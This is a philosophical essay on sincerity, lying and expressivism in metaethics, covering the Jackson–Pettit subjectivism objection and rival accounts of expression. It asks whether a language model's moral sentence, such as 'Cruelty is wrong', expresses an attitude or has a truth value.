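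A speaker can also meet Ridge's condition and still mislead people. Persecutors hunting St Athanasius met him rowing on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past. He believed what he said, and knew that he believed it. In his Swedish essay *Ärligt talat*, Eriksson accepts Ridge's condition as necessary but denies that it is sufficient. His longer English paper describes a stricter kind of sincerity, which he calls a communicative virtue. The speaker must also want the hearer to learn of the state she thinks she is expressing, must not want the hearer to credit her with states she thinks she lacks, and must have good reason for expressing what she does. The last requirement is meant for cases like that of David, a sex addict who promises his wife yet again to be faithful. He believes that he intends to keep the promise, but his record gives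 him little reason to trust himself.

Some readers reject even the starting point, and think that Michael is insincere without realizing it and that Sara is devious but sincere. Eriksson's explanation is that "sincere" stands for several different things, which suit different purposes. What people believe about themselves matters if the purpose is to praise or blame them, but Searle's simple condition may be the right one for explaining what a sincere assertion reveals about a speaker's mind. Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, argue that there are counterexamples to the view that an insincere assertion is one the speaker does not believe, and also to several replacements, including the proposal that an insincere speaker does not believe that he believes what he asserts.

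Whoever is right about sincerity, Elvis can be wrong about what "Sorry" expresses only if something besides his own beliefs and intentions settles it.

### What a moral lie would be

The minister who condemns bribery is insincere by Searle's standard, and by Ridge's too if he is not mistaken about his own attitudes. It is less clear whether he is lying. People usually count as lying when they try to deceive by saying something they believe is false. Eriksson points out that a shout of "Hurrah" can be insincere but cannot be a lie, because it doesn't assert anything. If "Bribery is wrong" were no more than a boo, the same would be true of moral speech, and an expressivist of Ayer's kind may have to accept that.

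Expressivists who accept a minimal notion of truth can give a better account of lying. They can say that someone believes bribery is not wrong when he is in whatever state "Bribery is not wrong" expresses, perhaps a settled tolerance of bribery. On this view, a minister who tolerates bribery in this way disbelieves the sentence "Bribery is wrong", and he lies if he says it to deceive the voters.

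But a minister who "does not mind" bribery might simply never have thought about it. He neither disapproves of it nor has a settled tolerance of it, so he does not disbelieve what he says. He is like a salesman who calls a carpet Persian with no idea where it came from. He isn't lying by the usual definition, which requires disbelief, but he would be if lying only required asserting something without believing it. The difference is easy to miss in English because "He doesn't think it's wrong" can describe both this minister and one who tolerates bribery.

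Eriksson also requires that a lie be false. In one example, Jane believes that Bush is still president and wants to deceive John, so she tells him that Obama is. Obama is in fact president, so Eriksson concludes that Jane was insincere and tried to lie but failed.

The requirement that a lie be false also gives a surprising result for hypocrites, who mostly say things that other people accept. If bribery is wrong, then the minister told the truth, and he too only tried to lie. A minimalist expressivist who calls his sentence true condemns bribery by doing so, and therefore has to make a moral judgment to decide whether he lied. This is less peculiar than it sounds, since deciding whether Jane lied requires a judgment about who is president. On Sissela Bok's definition, an intentionally deceptive statement is a lie whether or not it is false, so the moral judgment is unnecessary.

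Listeners who can tell the minister is insincere are likely to say "That's true, but you don't believe it." Subjectivists have as much trouble explaining that reply as they do a chatbot's moral sentence. Expressivists can make sense of it, since they deny that the sentence describes the minister's attitudes.

The minister's deputy, by contrast, believes that she disapproves of bribery. Her parents condemned it, and she always has too. Yet she feels no reluctance when a contractor offers her money, no annoyance when colleagues take it, and no inclination to report them. When she says "Bribery is wrong", she isn't lying, because she thinks she believes it. She doesn't meet Searle's condition but does meet Ridge's. Neither result changes what her sentence means, and for an expressivist it still expresses disapproval.

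An expressivist might question whether the deputy lacks the attitude. If disapproval is partly a readiness to speak against something, she has at least some of it. The case is more convincing if disapproval is a feeling or an intention, because people can be wrong about what they feel, and David's promises suggest that they can also be wrong about what they intend.

### Expression and motivation

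Expressivists often support their view with an argument about motivation. *The motivation argument and motivational internalism* (Eggers 2015) discusses a version by Russ Shafer-Landau. The argument is that anyone who sincerely judges an action right is necessarily motivated to some extent to do it, and beliefs by themselves never motivate anyone, so moral judgments are not beliefs. The first premise covers only sincere judgments, so the minister, who condemns bribery but feels no resistance to it, is not a counterexample.

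Joyce (2009), in *Expressivism, motivation internalism, and Hume*, examines this argument and uses insincere speech to show that a person can express an attitude without being motivated. According to Eggers, Joyce argues that a person can express regret by saying "sorry" without feeling any, because what an utterance expresses, in the relevant sense, depends on linguistic convention and not on what causes the utterance. In the same way, "Bribery is wrong" can express an attitude that would motivate anyone who had it, even when the minister who says it is unmoved. Expressivism about moral language therefore doesn't imply that people who utter moral sentences are motivated, so an unmotivated hypocrite is no evidence against it.

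Evidence that people *are* motivated does not establish expressivism either. Joyce uses the label "psychological emotivism" for theories in empirical psychology, such as those of Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene, and distinguishes them from the view about language. Even if psychologists found strong emotion in everyone who condemned bribery, that would not show that the condemnation conventionally expresses emotion. People who shout "The house is on fire" are generally frightened too, but the sentence does not conventionally express fear.

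The deputy is harder to exclude than the minister because she speaks sincerely by Ridge's standard, yet is indifferent to bribery. A defender of the motivation argument has to say that she only thinks she has judged bribery to be wrong. The argument is then about a state of mind rather than about what anyone says, and expressivists need a further reason to hold that moral sentences express that state.

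### Lacking an attitude and being unable to have it

The landlord, the minister, Michael and the deputy each lack a particular state of mind, but each of them could have had it. The landlord has other beliefs about boilers. The minister presumably disapproves of something, if only of people who cheat him, and he might come to disapprove of bribery after losing money to it. The woman who endorses Alexander's claim could form the belief if somebody told her what he had said. A person who had never been able to disapprove of anything would be a closer match for a machine without attitudes.

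Schroeder's arguments are therefore compatible with a weaker requirement than the causal one. Someone could hold that speakers must be capable of being in the states they express, even if they need not be in them. On that view, the minister's "Bribery is wrong" expresses disapproval, but the same sentence from a model incapable of disapproval does not.

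## The Jackson–Pettit objection that expressing an attitude amounts to reporting it

If expressing disapproval were just a way of reporting it, a model without attitudes would be making a false report when it called something wrong. It would then hardly matter whether a model must be capable of disapproval before its sentences can express it. Expressivists insist that "Cruelty is wrong" reports nothing about the speaker. Jackson and Pettit (1998) argue in *A problem for expressivism* that expressivists are not entitled to this claim, and that their view becomes subjectivism once they consider how words get their uses.

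The expressivists Jackson and Pettit have in mind argue that moral sentences are not truth-apt because they express attitudes without reporting them. In the broad sense of "report" used here, someone who says "The present King of France is bald" reports that France has a king, even though the remark is about his baldness.

### The argument from Locke

The argument begins with a remark by John Locke. English speakers could have used any other sound for square things, and they use "square" because they have in effect agreed to. People can't make such an agreement without knowing what the word is for. If someone asks a friend to use "Fred" for a shape but won't let her see it, she can say yes but can't use the word. Locke thought words introduced this way would be "the signs of nothing".

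Applied to "wrong" (Jackson and Pettit mostly discuss "good" and approval), the argument runs like this:

1. "Wrong" is a conventional sign, which English speakers use deliberately.
2. People can agree to use a sign for something only if they can recognize that thing.
3. If expressivists are right, English speakers use "wrong" for a kind of disapproval.
4. So they must be able to recognize this disapproval in themselves, and they sincerely call an act wrong only when they believe that they disapprove of it.
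5. If a firm convention ties a sentence to a belief in this way, the sentence is true when the belief is true and false when the belief is false.
6. So "Stealing is wrong" is true when the speaker disapproves of stealing, and false when the speaker does not.

Step 6 is subjectivism. Jackson and Pettit support step 4 by asking whether expressivists would rather people called things wrong when they had quite different attitudes, or no opinion at all. Presumably they would not. The belief in step 4 is about the speaker's own mind, so the argument does not depend on disapproval itself being a belief.

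Jackson and Pettit treat expressing an attitude and reporting it as compatible. A person who says "I dislike George a good deal" expresses dislike by reporting it. Blackburn accepts this and holds only that people *can* express an attitude without reporting it. Ayer had made the same point about boredom, which a person can express by tone and gesture without saying "I am bored". Jackson and Pettit agree about such cases but doubt that they are any guide to "That is wrong", whose words people learn as part of English and usually think about before using.

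Jackson and Pettit reject the reply that moral words sometimes just come out, like a wince. They find this implausible as psychology, since people argue and reflect about what to call wrong, and they add that it would not answer their objection even if it were true. People recognize faces without conscious reasoning, which is why witnesses' verbal descriptions are often of little use to the police, but when a witness says "That's the man", the statement is still true or false.

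The argument depends most on premise 5. Without it, the argument shows only that people who sincerely call an act wrong think they disapprove of it, which most expressivists could accept.

### Snow, cheers and orders

The usual defence is the comparison on which the parity thesis rests, that "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval without reporting it, just as "Snow is white" expresses a belief without reporting it. Jackson and Pettit reply that someone who says "Snow is white" still reports the content of her belief, namely that snow is white, which is why her sentence is true when her belief is. If moral sentences worked like this, they would report the contents of attitudes. Someone who approves of keeping promises favours people keeping their promises, so "Keeping promises is right" would report that people keep their promises, and it would be false if many people broke them.

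Schroeder calls the idea behind this reply the same-content account of expression: a sentence expresses a belief because the two have the same content. This is the most obvious way to relate "Grass is green" to the belief that grass is green. It doesn't require anyone to have the belief, so a model's "Grass is green" would express it as well as a botanist's. But Schroeder agrees that pure expressivists can't use this account, because they want the attitude to supply the content, and concludes that they need a different one for descriptive sentences as well as moral ones. Jackson and Pettit think that no suitable account is available, but the snow example doesn't establish that.

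"Boo" and "Hurrah" look more promising as examples of expressing an attitude without reporting it. People use them deliberately and by convention, and Jackson and Pettit are willing to grant that they are neither true nor false. But they think this needs explaining, because English speakers could have used "Boo" to mean that the speaker dislikes whatever is in front of him. A boo from someone who was secretly enjoying the play would then have been false. They don't think grammar rules this out, since it would be strange if syntax alone stopped people from making claims. They think "Boo" is neither true nor false because its connection to people's feelings is too erratic and personal.

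Jackson and Pettit draw a comparison with the word "but". "She is rich but honest" is true in the same circumstances as "She is rich and honest", although "but" signals a contrast. Following the philosopher Michael Dummett, they say that the contrast does not affect the truth of the sentence because the convention linking "but" with contrast is not firm or clear enough. If it were, the sentence would be false whenever there was no contrast. Firm and clear conventions are needed to separate what a speaker says from the other things she believes when she says it. For example, people typically say "Snow is white" only when they think someone can hear them, but the presence of a listener is not part of what makes the sentence true.

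An expressivist who relies on "Boo" must therefore accept that "wrong" has only a loose connection with disapproval. Most would refuse, since they write at length about the attitude that goes with the word. Also, as soon as a defender of the loose view says precisely which attitude he means, moral sentences acquire truth conditions, which contradicts his expressivism.

The explanation of "Boo" is doubtful, though. If an exclamation isn't true or false only because the convention governing it is loose, then an exclamation governed by a firm convention should be true or false. The convention that "Thanks" expresses gratitude is about as firm as any, and parents teach it to small children. Yet nobody thinks that a guest who says "Thanks" for a jumper without feeling grateful has said something false.

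Other expressivists compare moral sentences with orders. "Shut the door" expresses a desire that the door be shut, and it seems to be neither true nor false. Jackson and Pettit make the bold claim that orders do have truth conditions. Every competent speaker knows that saying "Shut the door" in the right circumstances is giving a command, so a speaker might as well say "I command that the door be shut". The longer sentence is true if the speaker is giving that command, and they conclude that the shorter one is too. Calling an order true sounds odd, but they reply that good English is not their topic. Expressivists can't rely on the oddness anyway, because calling a moral sentence true is perfectly good English. They also can't rely on the fact that "Shut the door" cannot follow "if", because "Stealing is wrong" can.

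Even if Jackson and Pettit are right about orders, the truth condition they have found is not the one subjectivism requires. On their account, "Shut the door" is true when the speaker gives the order, whether or not he wants the door shut. If moral sentences worked the same way, "Bribery is wrong" would be true whenever somebody used it to condemn bribery, so a minister who does not mind bribery would speak truly just by condemning it. This view is peculiar, but it differs from the view that his sentence reports his disapproval.

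Expressivists who heard the objection in discussion often replied that philosophy is hard, but that some account of expression must work because moral disagreement shows that moral sentences do not describe facts. Two utilitarians, one concerned with total happiness and the other with average happiness, can agree on every fact about a policy, including each other's attitudes, and still disagree about whether it is right. Jackson and Pettit answer that subjectivists can also appeal to a clash of attitudes. "I believe that Chicago will win the championship" and "I believe that Boston will win" can both be true even though the speakers disagree. Subjectivists can explain the utilitarians' disagreement in the same way, but they can't explain how each utilitarian can also call what the other says false.

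### Conventions about when and conventions about what for

In a review of the article, Ridge (1999) granted that people who use moral sentences express beliefs about their own attitudes, and that they do so through firm conventions. But he denied premise 5, that such a belief determines when the sentence is true. His best example is the question "Have you stopped smoking?" By firm convention, anyone who asks it expresses the belief that the other person has smoked, but whether he has smoked does not make the question true or false.

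Ridge also argued that a belief about one's own approval is not a moral belief, because a person can admit to approving of something and still wonder whether it is good. He thought it would be perverse for a belief that isn't moral to supply the truth conditions of a moral sentence. So he redefined expressivism to allow moral sentences to express beliefs, as long as those beliefs are not moral ones.

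Jackson and Pettit (1999) maintained in *Reply to Ridge* that any sentence that expresses a belief reports whatever the belief is about, whether or not the belief counts as moral. They also asked what a moral belief could be, if not the belief that a moral sentence reports. They have a point about the label "moral", since subjectivists would apply it to exactly the belief that Ridge excludes. But the question about smoking, which they do not discuss, doesn't depend on the label. They could say that the question reports, in their broad sense, that the person has smoked. That would only show that people can report something in this sense with words that are neither true nor false, so Ridge's example still refutes premise 5 as it stands.

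In 2003 Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar attacked the same premise by distinguishing an agreement about what to use a word *for* from an agreement about *when* to use it. English speakers agreed to use "square" for a shape. If expressivists are right, they agreed to use "wrong" when they disapprove of something, but it doesn't follow that they use it for their disapproval, or for anything else. Similarly, people say "Bless you" when someone has sneezed, but they aren't reporting the sneeze.

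Jackson and Pettit, in *Locke, expressivism, conditionals*, answered that some agreements about when to use a sign settle what it is for. A witness at a police line-up agrees to nod when she is in front of the person she believes attacked her. She could hardly complain afterwards that she doesn't know what the nod is for. Likewise, someone who knew exactly when boats and buoys must fly the flag for a diver below could not sensibly ask what the flag signified. They then restated their argument in three claims, which for "wrong" would read:

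- **A.** To use "x is wrong" for x's being a certain way is to agree to use it when we believe that x is that way and conditions are right for communicating this fact.
- **B.** We agreed to use "x is wrong" when we believe that we disapprove of x and conditions are right for communicating this fact.
- **C.** So we agreed to use "x is wrong" for x's being something we disapprove of.

The restated principle is better because its words about communicating let it avoid both counterexamples. The witness wants to tell the police who attacked her, but people who say "Bless you" are not trying to inform anyone of the sneeze, and someone who asks "Have you stopped smoking?" is not normally trying to tell the other person that he has smoked.

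The improvement makes claim B harder to establish. Expressivists may have to accept that people who sincerely call stealing wrong believe that they disapprove of it, but they need not accept that people call it wrong in order to communicate their disapproval. The purpose could instead be to get others to disapprove of stealing or to stop doing it. Some expressivists do seem to accept that moral claims are meant to communicate the speaker's attitude. Jackson and Pettit quote Blackburn, who writes that people who make moral claims express a practical state, "make it public, or communicate it". An expressivist who describes moral talk this way is more exposed to the objection.

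Smith and Stoljar had also pointed to conditionals such as "If it rains, the match will be cancelled". Many philosophers find it appealing to say that the rule for this sentence is to use it when one thinks cancellation highly probable given rain. Jackson and Pettit agree that this rule does not by itself show that the sentence has truth conditions, and they explain why their argument does not imply that it does. Thinking cancellation probable given rain is not the same as thinking some single proposition probable, so there is no belief that could give the sentence its truth conditions. In the moral case there is such a belief, namely that one disapproves.

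Jackson and Pettit let the speaker's confidence regulate her use of the sentence about the match directly, without a further belief about how confident she is. This concession weakens their objection more than they allow. If they required the further belief, their own principle would threaten to make the sentence a report of her confidence. An expressivist can ask why disapproval should not regulate the use of "wrong" just as directly. Jackson and Pettit answer that expressivists must appeal to an epistemic state, such as a belief or a degree of confidence, and that the only such states available to expressivists are beliefs about attitudes. Locke's remark gives this some support, because a person who couldn't tell what she disapproved of would struggle to follow a rule about disapproval. But a person who couldn't tell how confident she was would have the same trouble using the sentence about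 the match.

### Conditions of use and conditions of truth

James Dreier replied in 2004 with a test for truth conditions, which Suikkanen describes in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*. Dreier accepted that moral sentences have conditions of proper use, and that these involve the speaker's attitudes. He was willing to call them truth conditions of an "esoteric" kind, but he denied that they play the same role in logic as real ones. A person can properly say "Open the door!" only if she is in a position to command someone, but it would be absurd to argue "Open the door! Therefore, I have commanded something." In the same way, "Abortion is wrong; therefore, I have at least one moral attitude" is not a valid inference. It would be valid if the premise were true only when the speaker disapproved of abortion.

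The test is good evidence that subjectivists are wrong about moral sentences, but it is less clear that it saves expressivism. Jackson and Pettit find subjectivism counter-intuitive themselves and think that expressivism leads to it, so they can welcome evidence against subjectivism. To show that expressivism does not lead there, Dreier needs a sentence with a condition of proper use that is not a truth condition. He offers the order as an example, but Jackson and Pettit have already maintained that orders are true when the speaker gives them. They could keep that position by accepting that "Open the door! Therefore, I have commanded something" is valid after all, though most people would rather give up premise 5.

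Ridge returned to the argument in the 2006 paper that proposed his condition for sincerity. Suikkanen reports that he found a hidden premise in the argument, that if sincerely making an utterance requires having a certain belief, the utterance is true exactly when that belief is true. The premise fails for "Grass is green". Sincerely asserting this may require believing that one believes it, but the sentence is true because of the colour of grass. Claim A avoids this example too, since people who talk about grass are not usually trying to communicate facts about their beliefs. But an expressivist can then say that people who call stealing wrong are not usually trying to communicate facts about their attitudes.

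Schroeder turns the comparison with grass into a general reply. If the condition for using "Stealing is wrong" is that the speaker disapproves of stealing, then by the parity thesis the condition for using "Grass is green" is that the speaker believes that grass is green. Nobody concludes that "Grass is green" is true whenever the speaker believes it, so expressivists have no reason to conclude that "Stealing is wrong" is true whenever the speaker disapproves of stealing. In his earlier paper, Schroeder gives the example of a woman who thinks that John McCain is president of the United States and says so. She is wrong about the presidency but makes no mistake about English, because the rule she followed concerned what she believed.

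Schroeder takes Jackson and Pettit to hold that the rule for "Grass is green" is to assert it when grass is green. This is not quite fair to their later paper, where the rule for "x is square" also mentions the speaker's belief. They get the sentence's truth condition from what the belief is about, and treat "wrong" the same way, starting from the belief that one disapproves.

Expressivists can still answer by appealing to parity. The rule that Jackson and Pettit propose for "wrong" requires the speaker to have a belief about her own mind, and their rule for "square" does not. If nobody can follow a rule about her own state of mind without believing that she is in that state, then speakers need such a belief for "square" too, and "x is square" may turn out to report what they believe. If speakers can follow the rule for "square" without such a belief, expressivists can say the same of "wrong"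 and reject claim B. To resist this, Jackson and Pettit would have to show that beliefs can regulate the use of words directly and disapproval cannot, but they only assert something close to this.

So the objection does not prove that expressivists must be subjectivists. But it does show that they cannot simply point to "Snow is white" and say that moral sentences express attitudes "like that". Schroeder thinks they must explain even descriptive sentences by the conditions under which speakers may assert them, and then derive truth conditions. He admits that this is highly controversial and may be false.

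### Suikkanen's variant

Suikkanen finds these replies plausible, and in 2009 he offered an argument that makes no claim about what moral sentences report. He says that any meaningful sentence has norms for its correct use, so each speaker should accept as trivial that stealing is wrong if and only if she can now use "Stealing is wrong" correctly. He argues that sincerity is the only relevant norm for expressivists, because they recognize no moral facts for the sentence to fit. A racist who sincerely says that it is wrong to grant minorities equal rights has met that norm, and an expressivist who calls his statement false is only expressing an opposing attitude. Since a speaker is sincere when she disapproves (or, on Ridge's theory, when she believes that she does), each speaker must accept that stealing is wrong if and only if she now disapproves of stealing, and likewise for every other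 act. Each person's disapproval is then a perfect guide to what is wrong, even though "wrong" does not *mean* that the speaker disapproves.

Schroeder replies that "correctly" changes meaning during the argument. If it means "truly", expressivists deny that sincerity is enough. If it means that the speaker is in a position to assert the sentence, the same reasoning yields "Grass is green if and only if I now believe that it is." A speaker can't comfortably deny this about grass, but she can deny that all and only the things she believes to be green are green, simply by admitting that her beliefs are incomplete or fallible. Suikkanen anticipates this comparison and argues that people know what it would be for grass not to match their beliefs, but expressivists have not explained what it would be for an act they disapprove of not to be wrong. This is a fair demand for an account of moral error,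 but it doesn't show that attitudes settle what is wrong.

His argument would also have an odd result for a machine. A system without attitudes that worked through the argument would conclude that nothing is wrong, while its user would conclude that cruelty is wrong.

### What a collapse into subjectivism would mean for a model's sentence

If the objection had succeeded, "Cruelty is wrong" would be true exactly when the speaker disapproves of cruelty. When a machine writes the sentence and nobody holds the attitude, its truth value would then depend on whether it has a speaker. If either the model or the company behind it counts as the speaker, the sentence would be false, because neither disapproves of cruelty. If there is no speaker, the sentence would have no truth value, because there is nobody whose attitude could make it true or false. The same would hold for "I am hungry" if the wind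 blew those letters into the sand.

If "Cruelty is wrong" is false when the model produces it, because the model lacks the disapproval the sentence reports, then "Cruelty is not wrong" should be true when the model produces it. The model would then speak truly whenever it excused cruelty. A subjectivist could avoid this by saying that "not wrong" reports a positive tolerance, which the model also lacks. But then both sentences are false, and "not" no longer turns a false sentence into a true one.

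Or suppose that the sentence has no truth value because it has no speaker. The user, who hates cruelty, copies it into an email to her sister and sincerely means it. The sentence is now true, although she has added no information about cruelty and changed none of the words.

If the objection fails, the model's lack of disapproval has no bearing on whether its sentence is true. Expressivists like Ayer hold that the sentence, like every other moral sentence, is neither true nor false. Expressivists who accept a minimal notion of truth can call it true, provided it is an English sentence with its usual meaning.

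### A user who replies "That's true"

The user who asked about the boys and the cat reads "Cruelty is wrong" on the screen and types "That's true." She means it, and she is convinced that language models feel nothing.

Suppose a model writes "Cruelty is wrong" and a user replies "That's true", though she is sure the model doesn't disapprove of cruelty. If subjectivists are right and the model is the speaker, "that" refers to the claim that the model disapproves of cruelty, so she has agreed to something she is sure is false. Perhaps she means that *she* disapproves of cruelty, but English has other ways of saying so. When a friend says "I'm hungry", the reply "That's true" is about the friend's hunger, and someone who is also hungry says "So am I." Nobody answers "Cruelty is wrong" with "So do I." If the sentence has no speaker, her reply is even harder to understand, because there is no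 claim for "that" to refer to.

She would have similar trouble reporting the exchange to anyone. In the blog post *Moral Subjectivism*, Brian (2003) imagines a Mr Bigot who says "Homosexuality is wrong". Brian reports, "Mr Bigot said that homosexuality is wrong." The report seems obviously right. But if "wrong" meant "disapproved of by me", Brian would be saying that Mr Bigot had made a claim about Brian's attitudes. Likewise, a user who told her sister "The chatbot said that cruelty is wrong" would be saying that the chatbot had made a claim about the user's attitudes. A subjectivist could reply that in reported speech "wrong" refers to the attitudes of the original speaker. The user would then be telling her sister that the chatbot claimed to disapprove of cruelty, and she may well think that it made no such claim.

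Expressivists who accept minimal truth can easily explain her reply. By typing "That's true", she expresses her own disapproval of cruelty, and it doesn't matter that the sentence she agreed with came from something that lacks that attitude. She could add "not that it matters to you" without contradicting herself. Cognitivists who are not subjectivists can explain the reply just as easily, so it gives expressivists no advantage over them.

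Jackson and Pettit might dismiss all this as a fact about usage, as they did when people objected to calling orders true, but they rely on usage themselves when they point out that English speakers call moral sentences true. They also do not need to dismiss it, since they do not think subjectivism is correct. If their objection had worked, the sensible response would have been to give up expressivism, not to tell the user she had agreed to a falsehood. Only someone willing to accept subjectivism has a reason to call the model's sentence false on the ground that the model does not disapprove of cruelty.

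## Rival accounts of how a sentence expresses an attitude, applied to machine output

Expressivists can resist Jackson and Pettit's argument, but they still have to explain what it is for a sentence to express an attitude. Gibbard wrote in 1990 that almost everyone would accept that words express judgments, as if the relation needed no explaining. But Schroeder argues that the uncontroversial senses of "express" are no use to a pure expressivist, and that the more useful a sense is, the more controversial it is.

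The rival accounts give different results for a model's "Cruelty is wrong" when nobody disapproves of cruelty. This comparison assumes that the model's sentence is ordinary English, which some philosophers would dispute on other grounds.

*Expressing Moral Belief* (Hengst 2022) sets four requirements for an account of expression that expressivists could use. It must let people express states they are not in. What a sentence expresses must not depend on one speaker's intentions. The account must not presuppose the sentence's meaning, as the same-content account does, because expressivists use the attitude to explain that meaning. It should also cover questions and orders, since English speakers join them to moral sentences, as in "If murder is wrong, what shall I do?"

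### Causes

On the causal account, an utterance expresses a state of mind if and only if that state causes the utterance in the right way. A model's "Cruelty is wrong" then expresses no disapproval, because we are assuming there is no disapproval to cause it.

The words "in the right way" matter more for machines than for people. Hengst points out that causal chains can be very long and complicated, so a causal theorist must say which of them count. Most people who wrote about cruelty in a real model's training text presumably disapproved of it, and their disapproval is a remote cause of the model's sentence. If such a remote cause counted, the sentence would express the disapproval of strangers who never addressed the user. The supposition excludes those writers.

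The argument from lies counts against the causal account even for human speakers, but Schroeder explains part of the account's appeal. It seems obvious that someone can say "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without expressing disapproval of lying, seemingly because she can accept the conditional without disapproving of lying. But that is a good reason only if people cannot express attitudes they lack.

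Hengst thinks a small amendment would let the account handle liars. A sentence would express a state if and only if, in normal and sincere cases, being in that state causes people to utter it. Under the amended account, unlike the original, "Cruelty is wrong" would express disapproval even when a liar or a model produces it, provided that sincere people usually say it because they disapprove.

The causal account also has an odd consequence if "normal" just means "most frequent". Language models might one day produce most instances of "Cruelty is wrong", and the sentence would then stop expressing disapproval even though no human had begun to use it differently. Counting only sincere speakers would avoid this, but the account would then rely more on sincerity than on causation to explain what the sentence expresses.

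### Conventional implicature and hybrid expressivism

The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "conventional implicature" for what words convey by convention without affecting whether a sentence is true. For example, "but" conveys a contrast. Stephen Barker and David Copp suggest that moral sentences convey in this way that the speaker has a certain attitude. On this account, a sentence expresses an attitude if and only if it conventionally implicates that the speaker has it.

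An implicature is added to a descriptive content, so the account suits hybrid expressivists. Suppose "wrong" describes acts as causing needless suffering. The model's "Cruelty is wrong" is then true if cruelty causes needless suffering, whatever is going on inside the model. The sentence also conveys that the speaker disapproves of cruelty, but here nobody does. The model has produced a true sentence with a misleading implication, like someone who says "She is rich but honest" and sees no contrast between wealth and honesty.

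Pure expressivists cannot easily borrow this account. Schroeder objects that if the attitude explains a sentence's content, it cannot be an extra that accompanies the content. Treating it as both would be like claiming that "but" means "and" *because* people use it to signal a contrast. Hengst finds the comparison misleading, because what "and" means might well be explained by a different convention, by which "and" conveys that the speaker is in a state with a conjunctive content. But Hengst offers this only as something an expressivist could try.

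Hybrid theories also differ in ways that affect how they apply to machine output. In *Hybrid Expressivism*, Schroeder (2009) sorts them partly by whether the attitude a sentence expresses varies between speakers, and by whether the sentence's descriptive content depends on that attitude. Daniel Boisvert answers no to both questions. On his theory, "Tormenting the cat is bad" roughly combines the claim that tormenting the cat has a certain property with a boo for whatever has that property. The property and the boo are the same for every speaker.

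Boisvert compares moral words with racial slurs, which describe people as members of a group and carry contempt for that group whoever uses them. If a chatbot's reply contains a slur, the word is still contemptuous, even if the chatbot feels no contempt, and a reader from that group has reason to object.

On Boisvert's theory, a moral sentence keeps its descriptive content even when a model without attitudes writes it. Ridge's 2006 theory gives a different result. On that theory, every sentence containing "wrong" expresses approval of some ideal observer, and which observer it is depends on whom the speaker actually approves of. The sentence's descriptive content in turn depends on that approval. A model without attitudes approves of no observer, so its sentence seems to lose its descriptive content along with its attitude.

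Schroeder argues that hybrid theories cannot have both of their intended advantages, which are explaining moral inferences as easily as cognitivism does and moral motivation as easily as expressivism does. To explain inferences more easily than pure expressivism, a hybrid theory must treat every sentence containing "wrong" as expressing the same attitude, even a question or a negation. He argues that such a theory does not explain why moral judgments move people significantly better than ordinary cognitivism does.

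He also doubts that slurs are a good model for how moral words behave after verbs such as "believes". Other expressive words are certainly not a good model. If a colleague says "Ann thinks the damned printer is broken", the annoyance is the colleague's, not Ann's, whereas hybrid theorists need "Ann thinks that cruelty is wrong" to convey something about Ann's attitudes.

### The intention to indicate a state of mind

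Gibbard's own account begins with a conversation in which Caesar wants Cleopatra to believe that pirates captured him in his youth. He utters words that conventionally purport to express that belief. He intends her to accept that he holds it, and to do so because she recognizes this intention. She takes him to be sincere, so she concludes that he believes it, and since she also takes him to be an authority on his own youth, she concludes that it happened.

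According to what Schroeder calls the indicatory account, an utterance expresses a mental state when the speaker intends to indicate to his audience that he is in that state. A speaker who is lying can have this intention, so the account allows people to express states they lack.

As with Davis's account of what speakers do, whether a model expresses an attitude depends on whether it has communicative intentions. A system that intended to indicate disapproval would express it even if it had none, but a system without any intentions would not.

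A user who is sure that models lack attitudes also cannot infer the speaker's state of mind from the words, as Cleopatra does. Yet the user still fully understands "Cruelty is wrong" and can agree with it, so understanding the sentence cannot consist in drawing Cleopatra's conclusions.

Gibbard noticed a problem with sentences that name the state they are about. Sherlock Holmes might say "I hereby express the belief that Moriarty has arrived", intending to indicate that he has that belief. His sentence does not mean that Moriarty has arrived. The reply "You don't thereby express that belief" would contradict it, but "Moriarty has not arrived" would not. Gibbard concludes that Holmes has not expressed the belief in the relevant sense. Schroeder complains that Gibbard describes the result an account of expression should give without showing how his own account gives it.

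The natural repair is to count only intentions that use existing conventions, as Caesar's does. English has a convention for indicating a belief in Moriarty's arrival by saying "Moriarty has arrived", and none for indicating it with the longer sentence. But on this account, the conventions of a language assign each sentence some information about the speaker's mind, which Schroeder calls the sentence's "ur-content". This differs from what the sentence ordinarily means.

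He finds the combination unstable. Creatures without a language who wanted to tell each other about their surroundings could point at a stick and say "stick", and a convention about sticks would soon develop. It would be much harder to set up a convention by which a sound conveys that the speaker *believes* something is a stick. If conventions can convey information so directly, it is puzzling that ordinary meaning must come from information about speakers' minds.

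Hengst replies that Davis's version of the account avoids this puzzle. For Davis, people can intend to indicate a belief without intending to inform anyone of it, as when they talk to themselves. On this view, the purpose of conversation is not to inform others about the speaker's mind. Hengst uses Davis's idea to define what a sentence expresses: a sentence expresses a state if and only if speakers of the language conventionally use it intending to indicate that they are in that state.

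This definition refers to the intentions of English speakers in general. A model's "Cruelty is wrong" therefore expresses disapproval if they conventionally use the sentence to indicate disapproval, even if the model never intends anything.

In *Expressivism, Inferentialism and the Theory of Meaning*, Chrisman describes how regular connections between sounds and states of mind could become a convention, much as Eriksson suggests for "Sorry". It then makes sense to say which type of state a sound expresses, as well as which state a particular person expressed by making it.

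### Sincerity conditions

Hengst prefers an account that builds on Searle's theory of speech acts. On this account, a sentence expresses a mental state if and only if speakers conventionally use it to perform a speech act that is sincere only when the speaker is in that state. "Grass is green" expresses the belief that grass is green because people use it to assert that grass is green, and only someone with that belief can sincerely assert it. The account also covers sentences used to give orders or ask questions, because those acts have sincerity conditions too.

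A sentence is linked to a state of mind in two steps. First, a convention determines which words perform which act, so French speakers promise by saying "je promets" and English speakers by saying "I promise". Second, the act has its own rules, such as the rule that people who promise take on an obligation, which isn't specific to French or English. In Searle's view, that rule makes promising what it is. Similarly, English conventions link "Cruelty is wrong" with an assertion, and the nature of assertion links that assertion with a belief, which expressivists identify with disapproval.

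On this account, the model's sentence expresses disapproval because the definition concerns the act that English speakers conventionally perform with the sentence. The model need not have performed that act, even insincerely. Hengst recalls Humpty Dumpty, who could not make "This is glory" express a belief about a knock-down argument just by wanting it to. By the same reasoning, the sentence should still express disapproval when the system that produced it wants nothing.

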